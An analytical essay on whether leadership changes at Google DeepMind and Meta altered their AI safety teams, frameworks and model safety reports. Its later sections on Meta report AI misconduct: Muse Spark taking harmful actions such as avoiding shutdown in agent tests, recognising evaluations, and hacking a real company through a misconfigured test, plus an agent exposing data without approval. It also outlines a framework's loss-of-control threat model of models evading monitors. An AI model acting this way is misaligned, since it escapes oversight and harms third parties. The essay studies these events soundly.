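The merger announcements were mostly about speed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis said in his memo to staff, published by Google DeepMind, that building AI "safely and responsibly" meant solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, and that this required "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. He named a vice president of product but no head of safety, and he did not promise safety teams any staff or computing power.

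The merger date is also less clear-cut because some effects of closer integration may have begun before April. In February, Alphabet announced that it would start counting DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its more speculative investments, because other parts of the business were using DeepMind's technology. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating for months.

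### How much did the alignment team grow?

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far in 2024. The team was therefore about 1.9 times its size at the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37). One version of the report is dated October 2024, but the team later dated it to August, so the second figure probably covers seven or eight months.

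Dividing the team's 2024 size of 30 to 50 people by 1.9 gives a size of about 16 to 26 at the beginning of 2023, so the team had gained about 14 to 24 people. This growth is believable because the starting size is close to the earlier estimate of 20 to 25 for the two alignment teams, although the definitions differ because the 2024 team also included people working on dangerous-capability tests.

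By then the team had two branches. One continued the alignment research, and the other, Frontier Safety, tested models for extreme risks. It had also written a Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out levels of dangerous ability and how Google might respond to them. The researchers had tested Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the openly available Gemma 2 for such abilities.

In February 2024, Google DeepMind put this work into a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation, as WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley, led it. The organisation also included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for current models, and a group that studied how AI should deal with differing values and viewpoints. The figure of 30 to 50 leaves out these other groups, so it understates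 how many people at the lab worked on safety.

The alignment researchers lost a leader that same month. The British government's AI Safety Institute announced that Irving would join it as a research lead (UKTN, 2024). But the work he had led continued. Methods for supervising very capable AI were one of the team's three main bets in 2024, and the team was still working on them in 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, closed its Superalignment team within days of its leaders' departure. Google DeepMind had other senior safety researchers who could take over the work, and its management chose to continue it.

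### Would the team have grown without the merger?

The growth figure for 2023 includes the months before the merger. DeepMind's alignment teams were also recruiting in spring 2022, and they encouraged people to apply even if they couldn't start for up to a year. Some of the staff who arrived in 2023 may therefore have accepted their jobs before Google announced the merger. Monthly starting dates would show how many did.

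Progress in AI could also have led to more safety hiring. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Shah described surveys in which DeepMind asked its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. As he remembered it, all but one named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about five weeks before the merger. Google may have responded to more capable models both by combining its labs to keep up and by hiring more people to study the risks, which would make those models a confounder.

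OpenAI's record supports this explanation. In 2023, the company created its Superalignment and Preparedness teams without a merger and before the board dismissed Sam Altman. One company is a limited comparison, but it shows that labs could expand this kind of work that year without changing their leadership structure.

It is harder to say whether the alignment team grew faster than the lab, because there are no published headcounts to compare. The team grew by 90 per cent between the start of 2023 and August 2024, so its share of the staff rose only if the lab grew by less than that. If Brain had been as large as DeepMind, the merger alone would have doubled the lab's staff and halved the team's share without anyone leaving. Even after growing by 90 per cent, the team would have made up a slightly smaller share of the lab than before.

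A fairer baseline would include the staff of both laboratories before the merger, including any alignment researchers at Brain. It would also account for Google moving more of its model-building teams into DeepMind in April 2024. The alignment team could do more research with 14 to 24 extra people, but the evidence doesn't show that Google gave alignment a larger share of its resources.

### What happened to the ethics teams?

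After Gennai left in January 2024, about three people stayed in Responsible Innovation and the other 27 or so moved to trust and safety. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, also left Google that month for Salesforce.

The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in the previous year, according to BTW Media, or about 17 per member. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said the change would strengthen and expand responsible innovation across the company, but he declined to say who would handle such reviews in future.

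The responsible AI teams moved into DeepMind in April 2024, after a year in a different unit from most of the people building Gemini.

| Group | Place after the merger | Change by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and dangerous-capability testing | Google DeepMind | Grew about 1.9 times from the start of 2023; joined Dragan's organisation |
| Responsible AI research | Google Research | Moved to Google DeepMind |
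| Responsible Innovation | Global affairs, Google's policy division | Lost its head; about 27 of 30 people moved to trust and safety |

These moves may have helped the ethics staff, because a product manager can ignore a voluntary review more easily than a standard requirement. Responsible Innovation's reviews had been mostly voluntary, and senior leaders had launched Bard despite its reviewers' objections. In the April memo published by Google, Pichai said the company was investing more in AI testing within trust and safety and standardising its launch requirements.

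But the reviewers' duties could have changed when they moved to a division that mainly fights abuse. A team devoted to the AI Principles can object to a product even if it breaks no specific rule. To find out whether Google lost this kind of scrutiny, outsiders would need to know how many reviews the transferred staff carried out in 2024 and how often those reviews led Google to change or delay a product.

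The available counts of people working on responsible AI at Google are too rough to show much about how staffing changed. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* quotes Google as saying in 2021 that it had "hundreds" of them. BTW Media's account from early 2024 also mentions hundreds of people overseeing AI outside Gennai's team. The number could have doubled or halved between those dates without contradicting either statement.

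### The alignment team three years after the merger

In 2024 the alignment researchers mostly left the practical work of making Gemini safe to other teams, because it took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about the dangers of future systems. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focused more on "landing things in production", which means getting safety methods into the systems Google runs.

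A new group called Deep Alignment works with the Gemini teams on training methods that should also be useful for later models. The interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The technique gave mostly negative results on practical tasks, so they moved most of their effort elsewhere. They have since helped build probes, which check Gemini's internal activity for signs of misuse. The team also works with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents inside the company.

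Shah and Farquhar argue that the change happened because models have become similar enough to the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research. This is consistent with a team member's statement two years earlier, in 2024, that practical safety work should not be the team's main job while models were still not very capable. Better models therefore explain the timing of the change more convincingly than the merger, which happened three years before it. But the merger had made DeepMind responsible for Gemini, so the researchers had a major product in their own lab to work on.

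The shift toward practical work has a drawback if it leaves less time for problems that current models don't yet have. It also makes the team's output harder to measure. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's work on safeguards against severe risks is unpublished, as are its recent experiments in which AI systems debate each other. The fall in the number of safety papers from Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the team was doing less.

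They give no headcount for 2026. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025, Shah said that Google DeepMind was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. His team especially needed software engineers who could put known methods into practice. Other parts of Google were recruiting for related work, including a security team that wanted engineers to help contain misbehaving AI.

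A headcount for the alignment team alone would mislead, because the team did much of the Frontier Safety work in 2024, but by 2026 that work had spread across many parts of Google. Ethics review had spread out similarly, but Frontier Safety still had a central group that assessed severe risks under a published framework. For ethics review, only about three people remained in Responsible Innovation, and Google wouldn't say how their former colleagues' reviews would continue.

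### How much influence did the safety researchers have?

Shah said his team's role is advisory. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Dragan, his manager, who can take a recommendation against the launch one level higher. If Sundar Pichai disagrees, Shah said, "Sundar's decision is the one that will matter". Shah rejected the idea that safety staff need a veto, because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. This arrangement works as long as they want to act on that information, but the AI safety team has no formal protection if the chief executive doesn't.

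Dragan was co-leading post-training for Gemini by then. Shah considers this an advantage because she has considerable influence over the model. The role also gives her the same conflict of interest that Mia Glaese faces at OpenAI.

According to Shah, the usual obstacle is practical. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running quickly, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. He said the company cares about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google, but he has reason to think well of his employer. His explanation is plausible, though it leaves open who chooses those changes.

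He also described different rules for different risks. The company tests every model before launch for behavior such as inciting violence or helping someone write a suicide note, and holds the model back if the results are bad enough. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, it sets a warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. If a recent model stayed under the threshold, the lab may release the next one without first repeating all the tests, because it assumes that abilities improve gradually.

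The alignment team gained staff, but tests for some everyday harms appear to have a firmer place in the launch process than tests for dangerous abilities. This complicates the impression that Google favoured catastrophic risks over everyday harms. The system for dangerous abilities also depends on a wide enough gap between the threshold and the point of real danger. An unusually large improvement from one model to the next could pass both points before anyone ran the tests again.

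### Which changes came from the merger?

The merger probably had little to do with the breakup of Responsible Innovation. Gennai's team was part of Google's global affairs division before and after April 2023, so it never came under Hassabis, and it had visibly lost influence before the labs combined. The merger affected the responsible AI researchers more directly, because it separated them from many of the people who built Google's models.

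DeepMind's alignment team was already recruiting and would probably have grown without the merger, but the merger seems to have extended the reach of its work. The Frontier Safety Framework applies to models across Google, and Shah and colleagues said in 2024 that their small team had led the company's strategy on the risks it covers. A separate laboratory that didn't build Google's main model would have had more trouble gaining that influence.

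Whether Google's safety work grew overall depends on how one counts the 27 people who moved to trust and safety. If they are counted as lost, the alignment team and Responsible Innovation together shrank by 3 to 13 people from the start of 2023 to August 2024, excluding individual departures such as Gennai's. If they kept doing the same work in their new division, the two groups together grew by 14 to 24.

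## What followed Demis Hassabis's move out of the chief executive's post in 2026?

Hassabis ran the merged Google DeepMind for a little over three years. On 5 August 2026 he gave up its daily management and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, without the title of chief executive, as Nolan reported. The same day, Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unrelated, according to Axios.

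In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that the lab would lose some of its independence without a chief executive of its own. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) likewise described a shift of leadership from London to California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. About three weeks later, news broke that about 90 of the lab's safety staff would move to another part of the company.

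### What the memos said about safety

Google titled its announcement *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that it was critical to "get the next steps right". Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" would not change, but that his main focus was delivering the plan for Gemini with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". In the passages quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, none of the three promised safety teams any staff, computing power or say over launches.

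Kavukcuoglu wrote of "velocity" in his memo, but Hassabis had also asked for "greater speed" in his memo on the 2023 merger. Neither memo contained a specific promise to safety teams, so they are weak evidence that Kavukcuoglu cares less about safety than Hassabis did.

### The transfer of the responsibility team

DeepMind's AI responsibility team was due to join Google's global affairs division in early September, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users. Drecksler writes that Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal broke the news after reviewing an internal email that announced the move.

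Team members told managers they feared they would become less independent and know less about what the Gemini developers were doing. If they knew less about a new model, they might not know which questions to ask about it, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. DIGITIMES also mentions a concern that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats. Some members asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

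Google answered that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This doesn't address the worry about access to Gemini's developers. In April 2024, Google had moved responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. The company may have learned since then that this closeness mattered less than it had thought, but it didn't say so in its statement.

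One argument for moving the catastrophic-risk evaluation team out of DeepMind is that it removes a conflict of interest. Kavukcuoglu's main job is to deliver Gemini, so he has an interest in good results from a team that reports to him. But global affairs also has an interest in good results, because its lobbyists have to defend Google before governments. A study showing that Gemini harms lonely users would be as unwelcome there as a failed biological test would be in the Gemini team. It would help to know whether the testers can still take a bad result directly to Pichai, and whether they can publish without the lobbyists' approval.

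Google may have refused the transfer requests to keep the team whole, or because it wanted this kind of work out of the lab. Either way, people who can't transfer within the company may resign, so the team relocated in September could be smaller by the following summer.

Helen King was DeepMind's vice president for responsibility in February, when she introduced *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) with Google's head of trust and safety. Her title suggests the team worked under her. If she moved with the team and still takes part in decisions about Gemini, it will lose less than the organisation chart implies.

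The press reports describe only this team moving, so Anca Dragan's organisation, which includes the alignment researchers, seems to have stayed in DeepMind.

### What had already changed before August

One of the engineers Nolan quoted said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis "for a while", and staff had heard rumours for months that power would shift to California. Some effects of the change in leadership may therefore have begun before 5 August.

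Alex Turner had also left DeepMind for ethical reasons on 9 June, after more than two years on its AI safety team. In April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Turner objected in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the contract put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts, with dates, his attempt to prevent this. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a body, appointed by Google's chief scientist, to review sensitive contracts. The cloud business, which sells such contracts, would hold two of the body's seven seats, and a review could delay a deal by no more than 10 days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that they had done so. They could dissolve it only after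 giving notice and revealing any breaches it had found.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. On 27 April, the press reported that Google had signed. More than 600 employees, including Turner, had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse.

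His account is one-sided, and he acknowledges that he doesn't know why the policy staff never replied or what Hassabis may have prevented in private. He also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks sometimes worked. But his dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that Hassabis's position as chief executive protected DeepMind's ethical commitments until August, because Google agreed to the Pentagon's terms while Hassabis still held the post.

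The resignation is much weaker evidence about safety research. Turner left over the military use of Gemini, and he doesn't say that his team had lost staff or computing power. In July his former colleagues were still describing a wide range of alignment projects. Counting his exit as the start of a decline in alignment work would confuse two disputes.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, suggested to The Verge that conflict over the contract was a factor in both Hassabis's move and Dean's departure. If he is right, an ethical dispute helped cause the leadership change, as one about honesty and oversight did at OpenAI in 2023. Johnston was speaking from outside the company, however, and Turner, who had lobbied Dean in person to oppose the deal, writes that no public information shows Dean left because of it.

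Hassabis said he left the post to have time for "the big picture". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that in July he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies building the most advanced models, which fits that explanation. His explanation doesn't rule out pressure from Pichai, since an executive who is losing control of his lab may also want to work on something else.

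### Did Kavukcuoglu or Pichai decide on the transfer?

Kavukcuoglu could have proposed the transfer, but he probably couldn't have ordered it alone, because he runs DeepMind and global affairs is a separate part of Google. Pichai has authority over both. The transfer was also part of a broader effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of the company, which makes it more likely that Pichai at least approved it.

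This matters for the natural experiment because Pichai was chief executive of Google before and after 5 August. If the idea was his, the decision-maker hadn't changed, and the new head of DeepMind was at most a willing partner. Hassabis's move could still have made a difference by removing someone who would have objected. According to Turner, Hassabis had tried years earlier to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, and Pichai had refused. This suggests that Hassabis valued the lab's separateness and also that he could lose such an argument while in charge.

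The timing is ambiguous too. Google announced the transfer to staff about three weeks after the leadership change. A large company can redraw an organisation chart in three weeks, but finding a new place for 90 people usually takes longer, so the planning may well have begun in July or earlier. Kavukcuoglu could also have influenced the plan before his promotion, since he already oversaw model development.

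A June draft of the transfer plan would show that the transfer did not depend on Kavukcuoglu's appointment. An August message from Kavukcuoglu asking Pichai to move the team elsewhere would suggest that it did. Based on public information, a single decision by Pichai to bring DeepMind closer to Google explains both events better than the theory that Kavukcuoglu pushed the team out after he arrived.

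OpenAI offers a rough comparison. In July, it put its safety teams under a vice president of research. A few weeks later, Google moved its testers away from researchers. Both companies were under pressure to release models faster, so that pressure alone can't explain why Google went in the opposite direction. But OpenAI still had the same chief executive, so a lab can reorganise its safety staff on this scale without a new one.

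### The Gemini 4 Argon report as early evidence

Soon after the transfer, Kavukcuoglu announced Google's next big release, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September (*Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and opened it to the public on 13 October. Two hours after the public release was announced, Google published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

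Google had been slower in the past. In spring 2025, with Hassabis in charge, it released its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called the document "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The whole improvement can't be credited to the new leadership, since Google may have changed its practice at any point in the year and a half between. But Argon gives no sign that safety reporting collapsed when Hassabis stepped back.

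The full account is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It devotes about 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the transferred team tests. These pages cover tests by independent outsiders and the possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Another 15 pages cover harmful manipulation, which is related to the team's research on chatbot users but distinct from it. About 30 pages or more cover loss of control, including Google's finding that Argon automated some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed it up from end to end.

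So the biological and chemical testing continued, but it is harder to tell whether it got worse. Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by early August, and the testers may have planned their work, or done much of it, while they were still part of DeepMind. They had also worried about failing to ask the right questions, and a danger that nobody thought to test for would be missing from even a very long report.

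The report also assesses alignment, covering cheating, overreach and specification gaming, where a model follows the literal wording of a task without achieving its purpose. This is closer to the work of Dragan's researchers, who apparently stayed in DeepMind, so it is better evidence about the teams that stayed than about the one that moved.

Little has come out about the transferred team since September, but this is less reassuring because employees cannot speak freely. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on 5 November that DeepMind staff in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they may say in public. Such limits could keep a decline in the team's access to Gemini hidden for a long time.

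Three months is long enough for outsiders to notice if Google had stopped testing for biological weapons or most of the team had resigned at once, but a gradual loss of access would take longer to show. The first Gemini model that Google plans and trains entirely after the transfer will be a better test than Argon, especially if Google discloses when the responsibility team first saw it and whether any of the team's findings delayed the launch.

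## Did safety work at Meta change when Yann LeCun lost control and left?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, thought fears of an AI catastrophe were badly exaggerated. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves, LeCun replied that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

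This makes Meta a useful check on the other cases, where either a new leader or pressure from rivals could explain a decline in safety work. If leaders' beliefs affect safety work, Meta should have done more of it once LeCun lost influence, an increase that competitive pressure alone would not normally cause. This prediction covers only work on catastrophic risks, because LeCun's doubts were mainly about machines escaping human control and give little reason to expect a change in responsible AI.

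### How much control did LeCun have?

LeCun had less control at Meta than his title suggests. He founded FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, but gave up managing it in 2018 to become chief AI scientist. When Meta (2022) reorganised its AI teams, it named him as one of three leaders of FAIR, with Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes. Pineau alone was to lead a new group of managers who would review AI progress across the company.

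FAIR also didn't build Meta's main products. A separate generative AI division took over the Llama language models in 2023. FAIR had always worked more like an independent academic lab, according to Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*

There is no public evidence that LeCun controlled the budget of a safety team outside FAIR or could stop a Llama release. He may have had informal influence, since he was Meta's best-known scientist and could put his views to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. He could also have discouraged alignment research within FAIR. But if he had little formal power over safety work, losing it would change little, even at a company where leaders' beliefs matter a great deal. A lack of change at Meta would therefore be weak evidence against the theory that leaders' beliefs affect safety work.

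### Safety work while LeCun was chief scientist

In June 2022 Meta moved its Responsible AI organisation, which had developed inside the central AI division, to a team called Social Impact. Jerome Pesenti, who headed the division, had decided that a central organisation made it hard to get new technology into products, and Meta spread most of his teams among its product groups. Pesenti had planned the move himself, so it was not a result of his departure the same month.

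Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to press reports. Most members went to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep working on responsible AI. This counts as a split among teams, and it is unclear how many members still did safety work a year later.

LeCun was chief AI scientist during both reorganisations, and neither has an obvious connection to his views on catastrophic AI risk. But they affect the baseline, because by 2025 Meta had no central responsible AI team left, and almost any central safety team it created afterwards would look like an increase in safety work.

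Meta had also started to plan for catastrophic risks. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, and in February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework to carry them out. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta published it while LeCun was still chief scientist and before Alexandr Wang, his eventual boss, joined the company. LeCun's scepticism evidently didn't stop Meta from adopting a policy on catastrophic risks, although the policy left out the danger he found least convincing, that people might lose control of AI.

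### The reorganisations of 2025

Meta reorganized its AI staff repeatedly in 2025, after the weak reception of its Llama 4 models that April. In May, chief product officer Chris Cox divided the generative AI staff into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which developed Llama. FAIR stayed separate. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reports that Meta cut no jobs and made the change to release products faster. The article's summary of Cox's memo mentions no safety unit.

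In June, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, and hired Wang, its chief executive, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August he sent staff a memo that put all of Meta's AI work into four groups:

- TBD Lab, which Wang ran himself, trained the largest models.
- FAIR, under Rob Fergus and LeCun, was to supply research for those models.
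- Products and Applied Research, under the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, put the models into Meta's apps.
- MSL Infrastructure ran the chips and data centres.

Meta closed AGI Foundations, which was only three months old, and moved its members to the other groups. LeCun now reported to Wang, who was 28 (The Decoder, *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*).

The press accounts do not describe any of the four groups as responsible for safety. One of them could have included a small safety team that journalists did not report on. Still, Wang evidently did not think safety needed its own group, and he justified the new structure by saying it would help Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term".

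Around the same time, Meta froze hiring in the division. Nobody could join from outside or transfer from elsewhere in Meta without Wang's personal approval, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Glover relays. Any increase in safety staff during the freeze would have needed his approval, so Wang had direct control over safety allocation that LeCun apparently never had.

In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, mainly in FAIR and other parts of Wang's division but not in TBD Lab. The news summary *Meta Cuts About 600 AI Roles, Automates Compliance* reports that Meta also automated parts of its risk and privacy reviews and eliminated more than 100 compliance jobs. Some employees worried that automated reviews would miss subtle safety problems. No public breakdown shows how many of the 600 jobs involved safety work. The compliance staff's work was closer to responsible AI than to alignment,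 and a company of Meta's size might have automated it under any head of AI.

LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company building AI that learns how the physical world works. He had reported to Wang for about three months by then.

| Date | LeCun's position | Where safety work sat |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | One of three leaders of FAIR | Responsible AI moved to Social Impact |
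| November 2023 | Chief AI scientist | Responsible AI reportedly split between generative AI and infrastructure |
| May 2025 | Chief AI scientist, outside the new product structure | No safety unit in the published accounts |
| August 2025 | Reported to Wang | No safety remit in the published accounts of the four groups |
| April 2026 | Had left Meta | A preparedness and alignment team in Wang's division |

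### A broader framework with looser limits

The clearest change came on 8 April 2026, when Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a revised framework with a new section on loss of control. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, the same day.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta's testers look for two kinds of failure that could lead to this. They might become unable to judge a model's safety before release, because new abilities appear faster than they can test them or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They might also become unable to monitor the model in use, because it disables its monitors or learns to avoid them. LeCun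 had regarded such dangers as remote, so the framework's section on loss of control fits the theory about leaders' beliefs better than anything else Meta did in 2026.

The framework also created a clear chain of command, in which a director of alignment and risk carries out the tests and reports to the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer must give the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work, but the framework doesn't specify amounts.

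Wang has to approve each release and also runs the lab that trains the largest models, so he has the same conflict of interest as Mia Glaese at OpenAI, with more power to act on it. One passage of the framework allows either Wang or the director to approve a model, while another requires Wang's approval. Employees can report violations anonymously, but their reports go to Wang and the director. An internal governance department also receives them, which gives some protection if the complaint is about Wang or the director.

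The new rules let Meta's staff keep developing even a model at the "critical" level, the highest of three, as long as the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". They have to restrict access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The Future of Life Institute's index lists Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta now tests for more dangers than before, but its promise to stop developing dangerous models may be weaker.

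### The safety reports on Muse

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. It is more than 150 pages long and credits an AI security team and a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" in Wang's division. The second team therefore combined catastrophic-risk evaluation and alignment with red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It must have been working before April, since the tests informed the decision to launch. Meta has not said when it formed the team or how many people were on it.

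The testers could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, and rated this risk "high". They lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding protections such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Meta also published unflattering results. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In a test of whether AI agents take harmful actions, for example to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark did so in 47.7 per cent of cases, while comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic never did.

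In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compared the next version with the first.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by an agent | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Successful attacks using instructions hidden in text (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |

The first three rows show large improvements in about three months. These improvements are better evidence of safety work than the length of the reports, because a company can write a long report without making its model safer. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Meta's staff found in April that recognising a test had affected behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations they examined. Version 1.1 also scored considerably higher than its predecessor on a test of how well it understands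 its own situation. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

As the last row shows, the testers had more to do because version 1.1 was so much better at hacking that they could no longer rule out a high cyber risk if the model had no safeguards. Meta was also about to let outside developers connect the model to their own tools, which made attacks on agents a practical problem.

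Meta's reporting became less complete at launch that autumn. In October, Meta released *Muse Wonder* (2026), a more capable model. It came with a model card, a short document that describes the model and its risks. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out that the model would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Meta promised a full report "soon". Under its own framework, Meta should publish such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but the framework sets no deadline.

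### Who did the work?

The April report lists Summer Yue as its contact. Yue had been vice president of research at Scale AI, so at least one of the senior people working on safety came from Wang's old company. The contact in July was Nathaniel Li, but that doesn't necessarily mean the leader changed again. Li had already co-written the April report (Menghini, Ney and colleagues, 2026), and the contact for a report isn't always the head of the team.

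In June, Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a company that makes security tools for AI systems. Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Friedman, the head of products, and Sanmi Koyejo to Fergus at FAIR (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). An internal memo called keeping AI systems safe "foundational". Less than four months later, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI staff go, and by the end of October most of the gain in safety staff was gone. A spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said the division was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

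Meta's publication record isn't enough to tell whether its safety work changed. The Future of Life Institute counts very few Meta safety papers each year, and the highest count so far was for 2024, when LeCun was chief scientist.

The framework, reports and test results together make it likely that Meta did more work on catastrophic risks in 2026 than in 2024. Other kinds of safety work probably did not all increase, because Meta had lost its responsible AI team and more than 100 compliance jobs.

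### The hacking incident

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Meta, had given the model internet access through a configuration error, and the model exploited a security flaw in a real company's systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) grouped the breach with similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

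Meta promised that a "full retrospective" would follow its investigation (Fortune, 2026). In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal rules on testing and disclosure.

The breach shows that Meta could write detailed rules about losing control of AI and still depend on a contractor's network settings to contain a model. It doesn't show that Muse Spark had goals of its own, because Meta's testers had set it to work on hacking tasks. Under the framework, Meta would update a safety report if the model was involved in "a major incident". Meta's decision on whether this breach qualifies will show how seriously it takes that promise.

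The disclosure came four months after Meta revised its framework, so it can't explain the revision. An earlier incident may have contributed. In March, an AI agent at Meta acted without approval and exposed company and user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it, according to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. But Meta published the revised framework only weeks later, alongside a model it had already tested for loss of control. It had probably begun that work before the incident, though the incident may have strengthened the case for it.

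### Wang's views, better models or the law?

Wang seems to take catastrophic risks more seriously than LeCun. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, had become an adviser to the company. In March 2025, Wang, Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security that discusses losing control of advanced AI. Scale AI also helped develop PropensityBench, which Meta used to test Muse Spark before its release, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*.

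Wang's first months in charge fit this explanation less well. He had the authority to make safety a priority in August 2025, but he organised his division around speed. The public signs of more safety work came almost eight months later, with a new model. A team needs time to produce results, so the delay doesn't rule out his influence, but it suggests the model mattered too.

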